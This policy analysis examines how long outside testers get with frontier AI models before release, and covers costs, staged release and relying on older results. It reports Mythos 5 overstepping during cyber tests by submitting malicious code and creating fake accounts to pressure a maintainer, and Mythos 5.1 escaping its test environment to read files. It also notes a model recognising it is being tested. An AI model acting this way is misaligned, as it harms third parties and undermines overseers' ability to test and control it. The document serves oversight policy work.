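Testers who know which dangers to look for can still miss one because they run out of time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers' access to models before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. In 2025, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 envisages up to 30 calendar days of government access, or about 21 working days. The longest review under the order would therefore last about as long as the European code's usual minimum.

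SecureBio was one of the testers of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. All the versions used the same underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. One had its biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections that the public would get.

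| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 15 working days from first access to final report |

SecureBio's dates apply only to its own biology tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but AISI may have had more or less time than SecureBio. AISI and METR both tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card. A list of testers doesn't show how much work each one did, so an official needs to get the dates, the hours and the exact model version from each of them.

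### How AISI missed a release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September without first giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the British government and at AISI (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

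The White House had reportedly asked to test the model first. Ticong's article doesn't mention this request or explain why Anthropic treated this model differently. AISI had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, despite a US government review and Anthropic's decision to restrict that model to selected American organisations. The British government said only that AISI was still working closely with developers, including Anthropic.

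The decision came soon after AISI discovered in July that models had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

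Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. The pause was reasonable while nobody could be sure that the tests would stay within their boundaries. But whether or not it contributed to AISI's exclusion, it reduced outside testing of hacking ability only weeks before Anthropic launched a new model.

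Anthropic's own tests suggested that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5, taking severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for the earlier model. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave and was well placed to check the improvement, but could not do so before the launch.

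Other outsiders did test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic disclosed that one testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The company rated the incident as low in severity. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, but Anthropic made Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards, generally available.

AISI's exclusion seems to have lasted one release, since its tests appear again in the system card for the 5.2 models. But the institute has no legal right to see a model before launch, so any developer could leave it out.

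### What a short test loses

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours on average to find a weakness in a model's safeguards, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour until the expert finds it. The chance of finding it within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/40).

| Hours of expert work | Chance of finding the weakness |
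|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 40 | 63% |
| 80 | 86% |
| 160 | 98% |

One expert working eight hours a day would take 20 working days to reach 160 hours. A government that allowed a little over one day would miss the weakness more than three-quarters of the time.

Preparation time further reduces the chance of success in short tests. If the expert spends the first 16 hours getting the test software to work, a five-day test leaves 24 hours for the search, and the chance of success falls from 63 to 45 percent. In a 20-day test, it falls only from 98 to 97 percent.

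Even 20 days of searching, or 160 hours, may not be enough. If the model had ten such weaknesses and the expert searched for all of them at once, with each find independent of the others, there would be a 17 percent chance of missing at least one. The same search would miss a harder weakness, one that takes 400 hours to find on average, two times out of three.

The calculation assumes a constant chance of success, which is unlikely to be exactly right. The chance may rise as experts learn how a model's safeguards work, which would make the early days less productive than the calculation suggests. It falls if they run out of ideas, and extra days then add little. Officials could find out which is more common if testers recorded how many hours each discovery took.

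If a developer in a hurry paid for more experts, they would only partly make up for the lost time. Sixteen experts could in theory do 160 hours of work in 10 hours, but they would repeat some of one another's attempts, and each would need to learn the system. More importantly, some of the work has to happen in order, because nobody can retest a fix before the developer has made it.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one round of repair and retesting, took about 18 days. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings within four days, waited another week for new versions, and then took a week to test them and finish its report. With only the first week, it could have reported a problem but not whether the repair worked. A second round of repair and retesting at the same pace would have extended the total to 32 days, just over the limit in the US order.

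Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, because testers then need fewer samples. But hundreds of pages of internal documents are little help if testers have no time to read them.

Testers also need time to build new tests, because models become too capable for the old ones. In its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs with its cyber safeguards switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

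Once a model always passes a test, that test can't measure how much better its successor is. AISI's staff presumably spent far longer building the test network than the model spent breaking into it. If they wait until the next model arrives to start building a harder one, most of the testing period will be over before it's ready.

### When releases come faster than tests

OpenAI published safety documents for new or updated models four times in the autumn of 2026. The system card for GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic released its 5.1 models at the start of September and its 5.2 models on 9 November.

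Two companies made six releases in eleven weeks. A single team that spent 20 working days on each would need 120, but the period had only about 55. The work also overlaps. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on the day OpenAI published the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Developers save effort by building on earlier assessments. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to another model's card, although it still reported new results on jailbreaks and the model's conduct. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for earlier models. Anthropic assessed the risk of misalignment in Mythos 5.2 relative to its previous assessment. Building on earlier work in this way is sensible if the developer knows that little has changed.

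SecureBio found a case where relying on results from older models would have been badly misleading. One of its tests measures whether a model will help a user get past companies' safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. With the separate classifiers switched off, earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent.

After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked all the requests from the start, so the flaw did not necessarily expose the public. But the model's own refusals are meant to be a second layer of protection when someone gets past the classifiers, and on this test the model had almost stopped refusing without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

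The underlying checkpoint was the same in all these versions, so checking it alone would not have revealed that the refusal rate rose from 2 to 100 percent after the repair. Officials therefore need to identify the whole system, including the instructions it runs under and the filters around it. A developer could give testers a digital fingerprint of each part and publish the fingerprints at launch, so that anyone could check whether the parts matched. If they didn't match, someone would still have to work out whether the difference mattered.

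OpenAI also changed the safeguards late, after seeing that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz judged only a partial solution. Any outside team that finished before the adjustment would have tested different safeguards from the ones released.

More time allows a more thorough study, but it can also make the tested version more likely to differ too much from the released one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day test. A government can avoid this by insisting on testing the final version, but testers may then have only a few days.

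### Earlier access and tests of what changed

The simplest solution is to split the testing into two stages. Testers can measure a model's abilities on an early checkpoint, since this takes the longest preparation, and use the last week or two to attack the safeguards on the version that will be released. They would also repeat a sample of the ability tests at the end to check that later training had not changed the results. AISI and OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when AISI began its attacks on an older model before moving to ChatGPT Agent.

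Early access takes up the time of developers' staff, who have to prepare and protect each version and answer questions. Developers must also either let unfinished models leave their direct control or let outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies follow a common standard and appoint one person to coordinate the work, so they don't negotiate new terms for every test.

A government could also test only what has changed. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year, AISI proposed retesting a model after a significant change, such as a new tool, extra training in a specialised field or the ability to handle longer documents. It also proposed retesting when outsiders develop better software for running AI agents or find a new way past safeguards.

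AISI described three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they show a worrying increase in ability, specialists spend another one to two weeks drawing out the model's abilities and developing attacks. A big jump in ability, or a troubling result from the specialists, leads to full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

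Using quick automated tests to decide which models experts examine saves their time for the models that seem to need it, but a dangerous model that passes the first tests can escape further investigation. If the automated tests flagged 80 percent of dangerous models, the experts would never see the other 20 percent. AISI acknowledged that nobody knew how well the quick tests could substitute for the long ones, or exactly where they would fail.

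A government could measure how often quick tests miss serious problems by giving a full test to a random sample of the models that pass. The sample should be random because officials who chose the models themselves might favour those they already suspected. If experts found serious problems in two of 20 such models, that would suggest that about 10 percent of the models that pass have serious problems, though with so few models the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

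### Whether a panel can rely on an older model's results

A panel advising on a minor update will often have a full set of test results for the previous model and almost none for the new one. Whether the panel can responsibly use the old results depends mainly on what the testers measured.

Test results on a model's abilities usually carry over to the next model better than other results do. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on SecureBio's main virology test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It did a little better on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology. A panel that had assumed the new model would be about as capable as the old one would have been nearly right on these tests. That assumption is riskier when a developer has changed how it trains its models, because abilities can then jump.

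One model's results on safeguards and conduct are a poor guide to another's. The refusal rate on the DNA test fell from 100 to about 2 percent between two closely related models, while the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations fell from about 80 to 30 percent between two others. A panel relying on the older results would have been too optimistic in the first case and too pessimistic in the second. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so even an identical score on a test of conduct might be weaker evidence for the newer model.

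Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model has a full test, and each of the next five releases is 10 percent riskier than the one before. A panel that compares each release only with its predecessor may approve all five as broadly similar, even though the fifth is 61 percent riskier than the fully tested model. Panels should therefore compare each new model with the last one that had a full test, and ask for another full test after a set number of releases.

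A responsible panel could rely on older test results for an ability if the developer described what had changed, quick tests on the new model showed no surprises, and the old result was well below the level that would cause concern. It should rely on older results for safeguards only if it repeats at least the most important attacks on the release version. Its report should identify every older result it relies on. If a developer can't say what has changed since the last full test, the panel should treat the model as new.

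### Staged release and testing after release

Another way to gain time is to release a model to a few users first. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, whose launch it had delayed earlier in the year because of the model's hacking ability. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026).

Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access. They could use a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers could use it too. A mistake in the safeguards would also affect fewer people, and the developer could correct it before the wider launch.

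Early customers are a poor substitute for a red team, however, because they have work to do and little reason to attack the safeguards. A stage that lasts a few days would reveal crude failures but not a weakness that takes an expert 40 hours to find. A staged release can make up for a short test only if the red team keeps working during the first stage, and the developer and the government agree in advance which results would postpone the next one. If the developer has already fixed the date of the wider launch, new findings may come too late to affect it.

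Testing can also continue after a model's release. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability on 1 December, two weeks after the model came out. OpenAI may have learned of them earlier, but the public and most organisations that might face such attacks had not. Late results can still help defenders. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

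Government testers need to keep their special access after launch because the commercial version's safeguards can hide the model's abilities and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, its usage limits can prevent outsiders from running enough tests. Testing after launch also works much better when the developer can still change or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a government has much stronger reasons to insist on a long test before its release.

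### What the work costs

To estimate the cost of a panel and a red team, suppose that every specialist costs $2,000 a day including overheads, that the panel has eight members who each work for five days, and that the red team has six testers who each work for 20 days. Suppose also that the developer provides free access to the model. The computing and support figures are illustrative guesses.

| | Expert panel | Red-team test |
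|---|---|---|
| Specialist working days | 40 | 120 |
| Specialists' pay | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Computing | None | $200,000 |
| Support staff and secure facilities | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The panel costs $100,000 for eight specialists to spend a week interpreting evidence, but they can conclude little if nobody has produced good evidence. The red team produces new evidence for $500,000, but officials may misread it without specialists' help. Doing both would cost $600,000 for each model.

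Sexton put the budget of CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, at $15 million and considered it too small for systematic testing. At their autumn 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would make about 28 releases a year. One panel and one red-team test for each release would cost about $17 million, which is more than the centre's budget. The centre also has to write standards and test other developers' models.

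One red team is unlikely to be enough. Specialists in hacking, biological weapons and model behavior have different skills, so a full review might need three teams. Three teams and one panel would cost $1.6 million per model, which comes to $16 million for ten reviews a year or about $45 million for all 28 releases.

Sexton proposes a budget of at least $100 million a year for the centre. The same figure appears in a proposal from the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of a federal AI bill. On these assumptions, $100 million would pay for full reviews of every release from both companies and leave more than half for other work.

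Computing is the least certain cost. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used 700,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1 million, five times the computing budget in the table. If each team needed $2 million of computing, full reviews of all 28 releases would cost about $196 million, and even the larger budget would cover only about half of them.

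Staff may be harder to find than money. Three teams of six, working for 20 days on each of 28 releases, would take 10,080 working days a year. At 220 working days per person, that is 46 full-time testers, with no time left to build new tests. Many people with the right skills already work for AI developers, which can usually pay them more than a government agency can. Sexton notes that observers across the political spectrum think the centre is short of staff.

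A panel needs fewer people than a red-team test, and only for a week, so a government can borrow its members from universities and other agencies. This makes panels attractive to an agency with little money. But an agency that can't afford to test a model itself may be tempted to have a panel read the developer's documents and count that as the review. An agency with $15 million would do better to test a few important models properly and announce which ones it had not tested. Even a much richer agency could do little with a model that arrived three days before launch.

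### The cost of delay

Developers' main objection to long reviews is that people have to wait for useful products. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during testing before release, the models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and helped its engineers complete software projects that would otherwise have been infeasible. A month's delay postpones work like this for everyone without early access. It also keeps a better tool from people who defend computer systems, whose attackers may be using other companies' models.

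Waiting can cost much more than testing. Suppose a new model is worth $10 million a day more to its users and developer than the model it replaces. Delaying it for 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, would cost $280 million, more than 450 times the assumed price of the panel and red team together.

Supporters of longer tests reply that a 20-day test doesn't have to delay a model by 20 days, because testers can work while the developer finishes the product, writes the documentation and prepares the launch. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Only the days the review adds to the schedule should count as delay, and giving testers earlier access reduces that number. Customers can also keep using the previous model during any delay.

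Delay is also usually easier to reverse than the worst harms. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, a delay that costs $280 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.28 percentage points. A delay almost certainly wouldn't lower the risk that much for a small update to a weak model, but it might for a model that is much better than earlier ones at attacking computer networks or helping make biological weapons. This is a good reason not to give every model the same test. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so officials would have to rely on the kind of structured judgement that expert panels provide.

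Critics also fear that a review meant to last weeks will take longer. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, acknowledges that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. A fixed deadline would limit the risk of delay.

Unplanned delays can do more harm than planned ones. The US government's order in June took Fable 5 away from customers who had already begun to rely on it. Sexton argues that such unpredictable decisions slow innovation and weaken public trust. A longer review might not have prevented the order, since testers had already spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards. But developers and their customers can plan around a review if they know its length in advance.

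The objection is strongest when only some developers have to wait. If a company delays its model while a rival releases an equally capable one, the company loses customers and the delay protects almost nobody, because attackers can use the rival's model. Applying the same rules to every developer in a country removes much of this problem, but customers and attackers can still turn to foreign developers' models or to models that anyone can download. Before asking for a delay, officials should check which models are already available and how much the new one would add.
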